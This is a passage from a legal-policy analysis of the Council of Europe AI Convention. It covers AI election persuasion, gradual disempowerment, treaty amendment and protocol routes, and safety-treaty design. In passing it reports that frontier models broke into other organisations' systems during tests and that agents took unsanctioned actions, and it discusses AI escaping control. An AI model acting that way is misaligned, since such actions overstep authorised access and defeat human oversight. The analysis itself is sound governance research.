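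AI had a more visible role in advertising and propaganda, though none of the findings below shows that it decided a race. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 AI-generated advertisements worth over $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. In Texas, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a Senate candidate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Campaigns also experimented with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters (CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that a campaign's chatbot may make promises the campaign does not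 endorse.

The treaty is well suited to this kind of harm. Article 5(2) protects people's ability to form opinions freely, and the drafters gave disinformation and foreign interference in elections as examples of what Parties might guard against. Articles 8 and 15(2) add specific measures for identifying AI-generated content and telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.

Neither measure would be enough. Participants in the voting experiments knew an AI would try to persuade them, and it still persuaded them. Labels on images and video help only if someone applies them or can detect a fake. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots in a Brennan Center study could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

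A Party that took Article 5 seriously could go further under Article 16 and have developers test a model's persuasiveness and accuracy before release. Deciding what to prohibit would be harder. A chatbot that changes a voter's mind with true facts is doing what a good canvasser does, and according to paragraph 48, Article 5 does not change existing standards on free expression and political advertising. Parties can more easily justify rules against deception, such as invented journalists or false claims about a candidate. A government with a labelling law and a competent election authority has probably done enough to comply. The United States, a signatory, has no federal law on AI in elections.

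### Power that no institution can check

If a president replaced tax inspectors, police officers and senior officials with AI systems that took orders only from the presidential office, citizens would lose an old safeguard. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains that even a dictator needs people to collect taxes and keep order, and those people can refuse. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes also has a reason to treat them well. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and a state that lived on the profits of AI companies might become less responsive too.

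Article 5(1) accurately describes the conduct of the president, who is using AI to undermine the separation of powers and effective oversight of the executive, both of which are on the drafters' list. But the offender is the Party itself, so the same government would write the report to the Conference of the Parties and would probably control the national oversight body. The treaty's only specific sanction is that the Conference may restrict a state's participation in its work if the Council of Europe has expelled that state for a serious violation of the Council's principles. That would be unlikely to deter a president who had already abolished every check at home.

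The treaty also excludes national defence, so it does not cover the most dangerous version of this case, a coup with military AI.

A company might also gain power that no institution could check. If its models ran much of the economy and the civil service, a government might be unable to regulate it for fear of losing access to those models. Article 5(1) does not specify who must be using the AI system, so it would apply if the company used a model to blackmail legislators or break into a court's files. The article is much less useful against a company that grows by selling a better product. According to paragraph 5 of the commentary, the treaty "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI. The usual tool for that is competition law, which the Convention does not include.

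There is less evidence for this harm than for persuasion. Xinhua reports that AI companies spent millions of dollars lobbying against unfavourable laws before the midterms. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a "tech-industrial complex" in which a handful of American corporations control leading AI research, with support from investors and government agencies. Both accounts show a concentration of money and influence similar to those democracies have dealt with before, such as in oil and railways. They do not show that anyone has used AI to escape the control of courts or voters.

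### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues' main concern is a process in which nobody seizes power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
2. AI will do more and more of that work, because companies and governments that refuse to use it will fall behind those that do.
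3. As institutions need people less, people lose much of their influence over them.
4. A loss of influence in one area weakens people in the others. Companies that grow rich from automation, for instance, can shape laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.
5. People could end up permanently unable to direct resources or decisions, and in the worst case unable to secure what they need to live.

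AI could weaken democracy even if every system did what it was told. Wages make up about 60% of the US economy's output, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If wages shrank to almost nothing, companies would have less reason to make what people want. The government could tax AI profits and give everyone an income, but citizens would then lose political power, because they would depend on the state while the state would no longer depend on their work or their taxes.

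A reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages may disappear but points out that if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the people who own capital. A few people would then probably hold extreme power, rather than everyone losing it. The heads of the leading governments and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and there are few enough of these leaders to agree on a response. The reply roughly guesses that everyone losing power, even though AI systems do what their developers intend, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It adds that a slow process gives society time to react.

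*Also very rough response* answers that formal power may stop being real power. Much of British government is carried out in the name of a king who decides very little of it, and the owners of an automated economy could end up in a similar position. The warning is fair, but it shows only that owners could lose control, not that they would. The reply is more persuasive on whether every human being would lose power. The difference hardly matters for Article 5, however, because a country in which a few dozen owners and officials make every important decision has lost its democracy, whether or not they keep control of their machines.

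Jedlička objects that the argument treats people as passive. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on AI. Countries also differ, and the EU's labour and welfare laws might soften a shock that caused unrest elsewhere. The objection is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be global and permanent. But strikes work because employers need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that this need will fade, so resistance would have to come early.

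The available evidence concerns individuals more than institutions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The researchers looked for signs that the model might weaken people's judgment, for example by confirming a user's delusions or writing personal messages that the user seemed to send unchanged. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the problem had become more common over time, and users rated such conversations more highly. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in a thousand would mean 100,000 cases daily. The study shows that some people willingly hand their judgment to a model, but it does not measure how many decisions governments or companies have handed over.

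Article 5(1) fits this case badly because a ministry that automates its decisions to shorten queues is not using AI to undermine democratic institutions. Article 5(2) fits better because the drafters thought people's "influence" over decisions made on their behalf was one of two things democracy depends on. Article 7 also requires measures to "respect" individual autonomy, which under the commentary includes people's control over the effects of AI on their lives. The treaty offers almost no support for the economic half of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues begin with the falling value of human work, but the treaty mentions employment only in its preamble, which merely encourages states to consider the subject.

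### Harm from many small lawful acts

A government could object that nobody does anything wrong in a gradual process. A minister may take advice from a model, a company may automate its accounts, and a voter may ask a chatbot about the candidates. If each act is lawful and breaches no one's rights, it is hard to see how a large number of them could add up to a violation.

This objection often succeeds against a claim under Article 4 or Article 14, because the claimant has to identify a right and a violation. It is much weaker against Article 5, which concerns the condition of a country's democratic processes. A Party can neglect those processes even if everyone in the country obeys the law. Similarly, a state has to act when the air becomes unhealthy, even if every driver has a legal car. In the Swiss climate case, the European Court of Human Rights also refused to excuse Switzerland on the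 ground that its own emissions were too small to make a difference.

It may be harder to notice the harm in time. Article 16 requires risk management throughout the lifecycle of "the artificial intelligence system", in the singular, and a Party could reasonably examine one system after another. Suppose that officials make every administrative decision today and that each year they hand over to AI systems 5% of the decisions they still make. After 14 years, the share left to people is:

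0.95^14 ≈ 0.49

Each annual review would show a change of 5%, which reviewers might call minor. Only a comparison with the starting point would show that people had given up more than half of the decisions.

Environmental law addresses combined effects through cumulative impact assessment. EU rules, for example, require the assessment of a large new project to consider its effects together with those of nearby projects. The Convention does not expressly require anything similar for AI, but several of its provisions support it. Article 16 calls for monitoring of risks to democracy, its commentary lists duration, reversibility and changing real-world conditions as factors for assessors to consider, and paragraph 18 directs Parties to effects on society. A Party that assessed AI systems only one at a time would have trouble explaining how it was seeking to protect its democratic processes as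 a whole.

Such an assessment could use the measures that Kulveit and colleagues suggest: AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and the share of widely consumed content that comes from AI. A government could add the share of benefit decisions, court judgments and draft laws that begin with a model. These figures alone would not show how much is too much, and the treaty sets no limit. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to a reliable AI system could serve people better than leaving them with tired or selfish officials. That may be right for many decisions, so a high share need not mean that democracy has suffered. A better test is whether parliament could take a decision back and still find people able to make it. If it could, citizens have delegated the work and kept their influence.

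## How the treaty could be extended

The Convention has no common test for dangerous capabilities and no point at which a developer must stop. Its Parties could try to fill these gaps by agreeing on how to read the existing text, amending it, or attaching a protocol to it. An agreed reading would be the quickest option but also the weakest. A protocol could contain real safety obligations, but it would take years and bind only the states that ratified it.

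Article 22, on wider protection, allows stricter rules in both international and national law. According to paragraph 127 of the Council of Europe's commentary, the article safeguards "existing and future binding international instruments" that protect people further. So a government could not object to a safety protocol merely because it went beyond the Convention.

### Agreeing on a reading

Under Article 23 of the Council of Europe's treaty, the Conference of the Parties may make "specific recommendations" on how to interpret and apply the Convention. The procedure would probably run as follows:

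1. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes the Conference. The Secretary General may do so whenever necessary, and must do so if a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks.
2. The Conference adopts its rules of procedure by consensus, which means that no Party maintains an objection. These rules have to settle how it votes on recommendations, because the treaty does not.
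3. A Party proposes a recommendation, and the Conference discusses it, perhaps after a public hearing or with advice from outside experts.
4. The Conference adopts the recommendation, and each Party decides how to apply it at home.

There is no fixed annual meeting, and one worried Party cannot force the others to meet.

Under paragraph 132 of the commentary, recommendations are not legally binding, but the Parties should take them into account "in good faith" as a joint expression of their opinion. A Party may therefore depart from a recommendation, but it should first consider the recommendation and be able to explain why it is departing from it.

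In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), for example, the International Court of Justice refused to treat resolutions that the International Whaling Commission had passed without Japan's support as an agreement among all the parties on what the whaling treaty meant. But the court still expected Japan to give due regard to the commission's calls to examine non-lethal research methods, and Japan's failure to show that it had properly done so counted against its whaling programme.

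If the AI Conference adopted an interpretation of the Convention by consensus, a court could treat it as evidence of how all the Parties understood the Convention. An interpretation adopted by majority vote would carry much less weight against a government that had voted against it, and that government might well be the one where a frontier developer is based.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, is the best precedent for this method. It had 76 Parties by early 2025. The committee of its Parties issued its first guidance note in December 2012, confirming that the treaty's definition of a "computer system" covered smartphones and tablets. In 2013 the committee explained how the existing offences applied to malware and to botnets (networks of hijacked computers), and it later issued notes on election interference (2019) and ransomware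 (2022). None of this required a new treaty, because the drafters had described the offences in general terms. The AI Conference could likewise confirm that a general-purpose model is an AI system even before anyone has built a product on it.

The cybercrime committee also found that interpretation had limits. Some members wanted broader rules for police who need data stored in another country. A plan for a protocol stalled, and the committee's 2014 note only explained the narrow power the treaty already gave. Investigators could get new powers only through a further treaty, which governments started to negotiate in 2017 and opened for signature in May 2022. In the AI treaty, "intended use" could likewise be interpreted broadly, but a duty to stop training a dangerous model would be new law.

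### What a recommendation on frontier models could say

Two phrases in the Convention cause much of the uncertainty about frontier models: "intended use" in Article 16, on risk management, and "made available for use" in Article 3(3), the research exemption. A recommendation could deal with both, and with some related questions, roughly like this:

- **Intended use.** If a model has no fixed purpose, its assessment covers what it can do and how people can be expected to use it, including deliberate misuse. A developer cannot shorten the assessment by listing fewer uses.
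- **Made available for use.** A system is available once anybody, including the developer's own staff, uses it for something other than developing or testing that same system.
- **Testing.** A test stays exempt only if its containment is strong enough for what the model may be able to do, and if somebody outside the testing team has checked it.
- **Oversight.** A national body that can examine frontier models only with the developer's consent does not have the "necessary powers" that Article 26 requires.
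- **Reports.** Each Party reports which general-purpose models anyone examined before release, for which dangers, and what happened as a result.

Reading "intended use" to include reasonably foreseeable misuse should be the easiest extension to agree on, because it stays close to the text of Article 16. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to consider such misuse, so the EU would have little reason to object.

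Interpreting "made available for use" to include use within a company would meet more resistance. The treaty would then cover a model that engineers use for a year to help build its successor, while the successor stayed exempt. A government could object that a company does not put a prototype into service by letting five employees try it for an afternoon. The recommendation could exclude short trials, but the Parties would have to agree on how short, which would be closer to writing a new rule than interpreting the existing one.

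Paragraph 142 of the commentary allows the supervising body to be part of a government department if it is separate enough from those it oversees. A state institute that tests AI models could therefore qualify if ministers could not suppress its findings and it had a legal right to access the models. The UK's AI Security Institute would not meet that standard today because it depends on developers' cooperation.

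The request for reports has the firmest legal basis of the five. Parties must already report under Article 24, and the Conference determines "the format and the process". The Conference could therefore add a question about general-purpose models to the form without first settling whether Article 16 covers them. A government could leave the answer blank or rely on the national-security exclusion, but the other governments would see that it had.

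A recommendation could also endorse a capability limit as good practice. But it would be hard to argue that a Party breached the treaty by ignoring this advice, because Article 16 imposes no duty to stop, so the advice would have no such duty to interpret.

The early Parties would have to decide when to act. The first Conference may have only five members, which could probably agree on a strict reading fairly quickly. But a strict reading might discourage the United Kingdom from ratifying, since its ministers have described the duty concerning private companies as little more than an obligation to consider them. If the early Parties waited for the United Kingdom to join and the rules required consensus, it could block that reading. Acting early looks better because the recommendation would not be binding and a larger Conference could revise it.

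### Amending the text

An amendment could change the words themselves, for instance by replacing "intended use" in Article 16 with "capabilities and foreseeable use". Any Party, the Conference or the Committee of Ministers may propose one. Article 28 then requires these steps:

1. The Secretary General sends the proposal to all the Parties.
2. The Conference gives the Committee of Ministers its opinion, unless the proposal came from the Conference itself.
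3. The Committee of Ministers considers the proposal and may approve it.
4. Every Party accepts the approved text, normally through its own national procedure.
5. The amendment enters into force on the thirtieth day after the last acceptance.

The amendment procedure gives some influence to states that have not ratified the treaty. All 46 members of the Council of Europe sit on the Committee of Ministers, so Britain could help to reject an amendment even though the treaty does not bind it. Canada, as a Party, would have no vote on the Committee, but it could stop the amendment later by not accepting it.

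The requirement that every Party accept is the main obstacle. Suppose that each Party has a 90% chance of accepting a given amendment and decides independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is:

- with 5 Parties: 0.9^5 ≈ 59%
- with 20 Parties: 0.9^20 ≈ 12%
- with 46 Parties: 0.9^46 ≈ 0.8%

Real governments influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but the treaty would still become harder to change as more Parties joined. Delay is also a problem. The EU took about eleven months to go from the Commission's proposal to ratification of a treaty it supported, and it would probably need a similar procedure to accept an important amendment. Some technical treaties avoid this difficulty. Many amendments to the main convention on safety at sea, for example, take effect on a set date unless enough governments object. The AI treaty has no such rule, so a government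 can block an amendment by doing nothing.

The drafters intended this procedure mainly for "relatively minor changes of a procedural and technical character" (commentary, paragraph 149). Article 28 contains no such limit, so the Parties could lawfully use it to add a safety obligation. But the unanimity rule makes it realistic to expect mainly minor changes.

Even a modest amendment can fail. Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data-protection treaty, has an almost identical amendment procedure. In June 1999 the Committee of Ministers approved amendments that would have allowed the European Communities, the EU's predecessor in such matters, to join. The amendments needed acceptance by every Party and never took effect. Governments later dealt with the question in a protocol.

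### Attaching a protocol

The preamble allows for "further instruments to address specific issues" in the lifecycle of AI systems. An early draft by the Council of Europe referred to "binding or non-binding instruments" for AI "in specific sectors". The final wording is more useful for frontier models, because a general-purpose model does not belong to a single sector. The final wording no longer mentions binding instruments, but "instruments" is broad enough to include them.

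The Committee of Ministers would adopt a protocol, not the Conference, although the Conference could ask for one under its power to consider additions to the treaty. The usual steps are:

1. The Committee of Ministers gives a committee of government experts a mandate to draft the text, often after a study of whether it is needed.
2. The committee negotiates, and the ministers can invite non-member states to take part.
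3. The Parliamentary Assembly gives its opinion. Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* describes this vote as indispensable in making a Council of Europe treaty. The Assembly approved the draft AI treaty unanimously in April 2024.
4. The Committee of Ministers adopts the protocol and opens it for signature.
5. States sign and ratify, and the protocol enters into force after the number of ratifications that it specifies.

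No single government can veto step 4. The Committee of Ministers can open a treaty for signature if two thirds of the votes cast, and a majority of all its members, are in favour. If all 46 members voted, a protocol would need 31 votes, so the EU's 27 members and four others could pass it. In practice, ministers look for wider agreement, because there is little point in adopting a treaty that the important states will not ratify.

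An additional protocol creates extra duties for the states that ratify it and leaves the original treaty unchanged for everyone else. An amending protocol changes the treaty itself, so it usually needs the consent of all or most of the Parties. The drafters mentioned amending protocols as the way to make major changes, but for a safety obligation, an additional protocol has the advantage that a few willing states can start without the rest.

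The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on human rights and biomedicine, is the most encouraging precedent. In February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. The convention opened for signature that April and did not expressly ban cloning human beings. An additional protocol banning it opened for signature on 12 January 1998, less than a year after the announcement, and entered into force on 1 March 2001. About 24 states have ratified the protocol, compared with about 30 for the convention.

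The cloning protocol prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It applies whatever the purpose and whoever carries out the procedure, including private clinics, and states agreed to it before anybody had cloned a person. A human-rights treaty can therefore be extended to forbid a technique before anyone has used it, on grounds of human dignity. The AI treaty's commentary states that the Convention does not regulate AI technologies "as such", but this would not prevent a similar protocol, because it describes only the Convention and not later additions.

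But cloning was easier to regulate than frontier AI. Hardly any government wanted human clones, and no large industry depended on making them. The drafters could also define the prohibited result by its genes, whereas nobody has an equally clear definition of a model that is too dangerous to build. Even with cloning, the Netherlands declared that it understood "human being" to mean a person who has been born, which left room for research on embryos. The United Kingdom, which had the leading laboratory and where Dolly was born, never signed the Oviedo Convention and so could not join the protocol, though it banned reproductive cloning under its own law in 2001. Countries with leading AI laboratories could easily stay outside a treaty on frontier models too.

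Other protocols have had mixed success:

| Protocol | Opened | Ratifications needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oviedo: human cloning | January 1998 | 5, including 4 Council members | In force March 2001 |
| Budapest: racist material online | January 2003 | 5 | In force March 2006 |
| Oviedo: genetic testing | November 2008 | 5, including 4 Council members | In force July 2018 |
| Convention 108: modernisation | October 2018 | All Parties, or 38 after five years | Still short of 38 in early 2025 |
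| Budapest: electronic evidence | May 2022 | 5 | 2 ratifications by the end of 2024 |

The Budapest Convention's protocol on racist material shows why states may prefer an optional addition to a treaty. The United States has ratified the convention but not this protocol, which would conflict with its protection of free speech. If the ban on racist material had been part of the main treaty, the United States might not have joined. Putting safety rules in a separate protocol could similarly keep the AI treaty open to governments that accept its general duties but not limits on their developers.

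The modernisation of Convention 108 shows the risk of rewriting a treaty's main text. Its amending protocol updates the data-protection rules for all Parties, so governments set a high threshold for its entry into force. Every Party had to ratify it or, from October 2023, at least 38 had to. More than six years after the protocol opened for signature, it had still not reached 38 ratifications. It does allow a state to apply the new rules provisionally in the meantime, and a safety protocol could usefully copy that clause.

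A low ratification threshold does not guarantee speed either. The protocol on genetic testing needed only five ratifications but took almost ten years to enter into force. The electronic-evidence protocol has attracted dozens of signatures, but states have to change their criminal procedure before they can ratify it. The cloning protocol required much less, since many governments already opposed cloning and only had to prohibit something nobody was doing. A protocol that required states to create a testing authority and give it access to companies' models would be more like the slower examples.

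### Proposals so far

As of early December 2026, neither the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the committee that negotiated the Convention, nor that committee's successor appears to have publicly proposed a protocol or guidance on general-purpose models. The closest text is the Assembly's resolution of 24 June, *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026), which warns that a "super" AI could surpass human abilities and escape human control "with disastrous consequences".

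The Assembly asked the Council's member and observer states to consider "clear red lines" on certain technologies, a moratorium on developing super AI, and the need to regulate new AI technologies, including those meant for national security and defence. It urged states to ratify the Convention, encouraged those outside the Council to seek to join, and asked signatories to coordinate more closely so that they apply the treaty coherently and effectively. It also called on all governments to consider creating a multilateral body to oversee AI. The members evidently took loss of control seriously, but they did not propose extending the Convention to deal with it.

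The form of the text also limits its effect. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers replies when the Assembly adopts a recommendation, as it did after a 2025 recommendation on AI and migration. Bergamini's (2026) report to the Assembly proposed only a resolution, not a recommendation. The Assembly therefore addressed national governments, which can ignore the resolution without giving reasons.

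The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) took over from the negotiating committee in January 2026. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) makes it the Convention's custodian until the Conference exists and tasks it with promoting signatures and ratifications. CDNET may also propose common policies, including new standards, so it could already suggest a protocol or guidance on frontier models.

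CDNET's work programme lists eleven tasks to complete by the end of 2027, and none is a protocol or guidance on general-purpose models. Seven concern HUDERIA, the Council's voluntary method for assessing AI's risks to rights. The best opportunities to take up general-purpose models are a study of trends in AI, due in June 2027, and a report on the Council's strategy for emerging technologies, due that December.

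The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) records that members at CDNET's first meeting in April showed particular interest in quantum technologies, neurotechnology, AI companions, online hate speech, robotics and autonomous tools, among other subjects. The report does not list frontier models among them. The Council of Europe announced that CDNET has since adopted two more parts of HUDERIA, on consulting stakeholders and on roles in AI projects. CDNET's next full meeting is in April 2027.

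Work on another possible treaty is further along. In its June resolution, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe welcomed a study by one of the Council's expert committees on the feasibility of a legal instrument against foreign information manipulation, including disinformation. Such an instrument could help protect elections from mass persuasion by AI, but it would not address a model that helps make a pathogen or escapes from its developer.

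### The timetable

If the missing ratifications arrived on 15 January 2027, the treaty's deadlines would fall as follows:

| Step | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Last missing ratification | Five in total, including three Council members | 15 January 2027 |
| Waiting period ends | Three months later | 15 April 2027 |
| Entry into force | First day of the next month | 1 May 2027 |
| Conference's rules of procedure | Within twelve months | By May 2028 |
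| First national reports | Within two years of becoming a Party | By May 2029 |

January is an optimistic assumption. Moldova, Canada and Israel told CDNET in April that they were working to speed up ratification. If all three ratified, the treaty would have five ratifications, including those of the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina. It would still not enter into force, because three Council of Europe members must ratify it and only two of the five, Moldova and Bosnia and Herzegovina, are members.

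States that join later also report later. If the United Kingdom ratified on 15 January 2029, it would become a Party on 1 May 2029 and could wait until May 2031 to report on its frontier developers.

AI models change much faster than this. On 12 September 2024, a week after the Convention opened for signature, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Less than two years later, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months. If it doubled every six months, it would grow 16-fold between the treaty's entry into force in May 2027 and the first reports in May 2029:

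2^(24/6) = 2^4 = 16

The trend may slow down or speed up, so this is not a forecast. But even at half that speed, task length would quadruple, and the first reports would partly describe rules governments had written for much weaker models.

The Conference could adopt a recommendation on frontier models in 2028 if it settled its rules on time and a Party had a draft ready. An amendment would need the Conference's opinion, the ministers' approval and then every Party's acceptance, so it would be quick for one to take effect by 2030. A protocol would probably take longest. CDNET's current mandate ends in December 2027. If the ministers then ordered a protocol, and negotiators worked as fast as they did on the Convention, it could open for signature in mid-2030. If it then took a little over three years to enter into force, as the cloning protocol did, it would do so in the second half of 2033.

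Governments could add a protocol sooner if they didn't wait for the Conference. The cloning protocol opened for signature almost two years before its parent treaty, the Oviedo Convention, entered into force. The Committee of Ministers could likewise order a protocol to the AI treaty now, and states could ratify both together.

Before the Convention is in force, the ministers could also adopt a non-binding recommendation to the Council's 46 members with the same content as the draft above. They have issued recommendations on AI before, including one in 2020 on the effects of algorithmic systems on human rights. The news list in the Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* includes a September 2026 announcement of a new recommendation on education and AI. A recommendation on frontier models could be addressed to the United Kingdom before it ratifies the Convention, but would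 not be addressed to the United States, Canada or Japan. It would have little legal force but would give national regulators a shared interpretation several years before the first reports.

### Defence, membership and enforcement

The Council of Europe's Statute excludes national defence from its remit, so even a protocol could not regulate military models without legal risk. A protocol could, however, narrow the treaty's national-security exclusion for the states that agreed. For example, those states could require their security services to contain the frontier models they test, while keeping the results secret.

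Paragraph 12 of the commentary also confines the Convention to questions within the Council of Europe's mandate. That mandate extends beyond human rights, because the Statute also lets the organisation work on economic, social, scientific and legal matters. This weakens the objection, which a government could raise, that tests for dangerous capabilities belong to product safety and not to human rights. Under a 1964 Council of Europe treaty, the organisation already runs the European Pharmacopoeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, and its staff inspect manufacturers. It could presumably set standards for testing AI models too, if its members want it to and pay for the expertise.

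Membership is a more serious difficulty. The United States, Japan and the other states that helped negotiate the Convention can join without anyone's permission. For other states outside the Council, including China, India, Brazil and South Korea, Article 31 sets a stricter procedure. Once the Convention is in force, the Committee of Ministers can invite such a state only after consulting the Parties and getting the consent of all of them. The committee's decision also requires a two-thirds majority that includes every Party with a seat on the committee.

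Because admitting a new state requires unanimity, one small Party could keep China out, even if every other government thought a treaty on frontier models was useless without it. This rule makes sense for a treaty on shared values, since it lets democracies refuse a government that would join only for appearances, but it is less suited to safety, where the states that most need to be bound may not share those values. South Korea would probably find it easier to join. Its representatives told CDNET in April that they considered the Convention a valuable reference, and the country has asked for observer status on the committee. A protocol could have its own membership rules, but the Oviedo and Budapest protocols are open only to states that also join the main treaty.

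The treaty has no court or inspectors, and adding them would be easier legally than politically. A protocol could create either, but a recommendation could not, because the Parties have not given the Conference that power. The Council of Europe's anti-torture convention of 1987, which all 46 member states have accepted, set up a committee that visits prisons and police stations without waiting for a complaint. Inspectors of frontier models would need similar access to data centres and to tests that companies regard as trade secrets. A government that accepts visits to its prisons might still refuse them for its most valuable company, particularly if the inspectors came from countries with competing companies.

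Article 35 lets any Party leave the Convention without giving reasons. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends, so a government that gave notice on 10 June 2028 would be free of the Convention on 1 October. A state can leave the European Convention on Human Rights only after five years as a party and with six months' notice. Three months may be shorter than the time a developer needs to train and test a new frontier model, so a government that learned a model would break the rules could withdraw before the developer was ready to release it. A protocol could set a longer notice period and keep its duties in force for any model whose training began before the state gave notice.

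## A safety protocol or a separate safety treaty

A protocol to the Convention could contain almost any rule that enough governments accept. Whether safety obligations belong in one depends on what those obligations must achieve and which governments must take part. Several groups of researchers and campaigners want a new treaty for the most serious AI risks, and some of them think it would be useless without the United States and China.

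### What safety obligations would have to contain

A treaty on the dangers of frontier models would need a rule for when its duties apply, assessments before training and release, a limit on what developers may do, incident reports, a way to verify compliance, and a body that can decide quickly.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, found that most proposals since 2023 use training compute as the trigger. A regulator can estimate compute before training begins, and only a few companies make the chips needed. The proposed thresholds range from 10^21 operations to 10^25, the figure in the EU's AI Act. A draft treaty by the policy researcher Tolga Bilge would also ban every model above 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Leading developers have probably passed that figure since then, so such a treaty would outlaw products that many people already use.

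A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. An ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take this much after three years:

10^25 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23

A developer could then build an equally dangerous model while staying far below the threshold. Some researchers therefore want regulators to revise thresholds every couple of months, which is much faster than governments can amend a treaty.

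Compute is a poor guide to systemic harm, because in the persuasion experiments extra training for persuasion mattered more than a model's size. A trigger based on capabilities would work better for such harm, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. A workable treaty would probably use compute to decide which training runs need supervision and test results to decide whether the developer may continue.

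Tests also have limits, and the UK AI Security Institute has acknowledged that they cannot certify a model as safe. Luca Righetti, a researcher cited in the review, points out that a model that fails hard questions about viruses would probably not help a terrorist, but one that answers them correctly is not necessarily dangerous. He suggests designing tests that would convince a sceptical government, such as a randomised trial of whether novices could make a biological weapon with a model's help. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices came close to this. But such trials are slow, and if a treaty required one before every pause, the pause would usually come after the developer had moved on to its next model.

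Other researchers would require developers to prove that their models are safe. A developer would submit a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk stays below a limit set by the regulator. Nuclear power offers an example of such a limit, since the US regulator's goal is a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The same figure might be too lax for frontier models. If 20 models each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be:

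1 − 0.9999^(20 × 10) ≈ 2%

A damaged reactor mostly endangers one region, while an engineered epidemic could reach every country.

If a model fails its assessment, the treaty has to require the developer to stop. Developers' own promises are a weak substitute, partly because their standards could fall together. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to their competitors. A national limit has a similar weakness if governments fear that a foreign rival will carry on, which is the best argument for an international limit.

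Incident reports should include near misses. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in ten runs during the July 2026 tests. Most such events will cause no measurable damage. According to a comparison that Schwab and colleagues describe, California's and the EU's reporting rules have no duty to report near misses, no way to combine small related incidents, and no faster procedure for irreversible harm. All three gaps matter for loss of control, where a series of minor escapes may be the only warning.

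To verify compliance, governments could trace chips through sales and customs records, require cloud companies to identify large customers, look for data centres by satellite, and send inspectors. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the easiest to use. Monitoring devices inside the chips are the hardest option because they need more research and perhaps new hardware.

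### What a protocol could hold

| Element | Place in a protocol to the Convention |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Fits, if experts can revise it without a treaty amendment |
| Assessment before training and release | Fits well, as a stricter version of Article 16 |
| Incident reports | Fit well, as an extension of information exchange under Article 25 |
| Limit or pause | Possible, but strains the Convention's purpose |
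| Verification | Inspections of civilian developers are possible; a full count of compute exceeds the Council's mandate |
| Body that decides quickly | Possible, but the Conference of the Parties is unsuited to the task |

A pause fits the Convention's purpose as long as officials can show that a particular model threatens people's lives. A compute cap is harder to justify on that basis because it stops every large training run, including harmless ones. A developer could also challenge the cap at the European Court of Human Rights as interference with its property, and the judges would ask whether the cap was proportionate. The government would have a good answer if it had test results, but would have more difficulty if it could cite only a number of operations.

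The Council of Europe's mandate causes the most trouble for verification, and no wording in a protocol can fully solve this problem. Counting compute works only if inspectors can count all of it, but the Council's Statute excludes national defence. A government could therefore move a large training run into a military data centre, and the inspectors would have no right to ask about it.

The Conference of the Parties would be too slow to decide on a pause because it has no fixed meetings, and its recommendations are not binding. A protocol could give the decision to a standing committee of experts instead, but none of the Council's existing expert bodies can order a company to stop work within days.

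### Proposals for a separate treaty

Scholefield and colleagues use their review to propose a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which developers may continue unless public evaluators find the risk unacceptable. It would work roughly as follows:

1. National AI safety institutes set a compute threshold and keep it up to date.
2. Developers above the threshold undergo audits of their models, their security and their management. Public evaluators examine each model's inner workings at intervals during training.
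3. If the institutes are not convinced that the risk is acceptable, governments make the developer pause.
4. Governments check compliance through chip sales, cloud companies' reports, remote monitoring and inspections.

The treaty would ideally cover military models too. Scholefield and colleagues think it would be effective only if the United States and China join. It would address loss of control and weapons uplift directly, but it would do little about harm to society as a whole, because their proposal excludes systemic risks such as harm to the labour market and greater global inequality.

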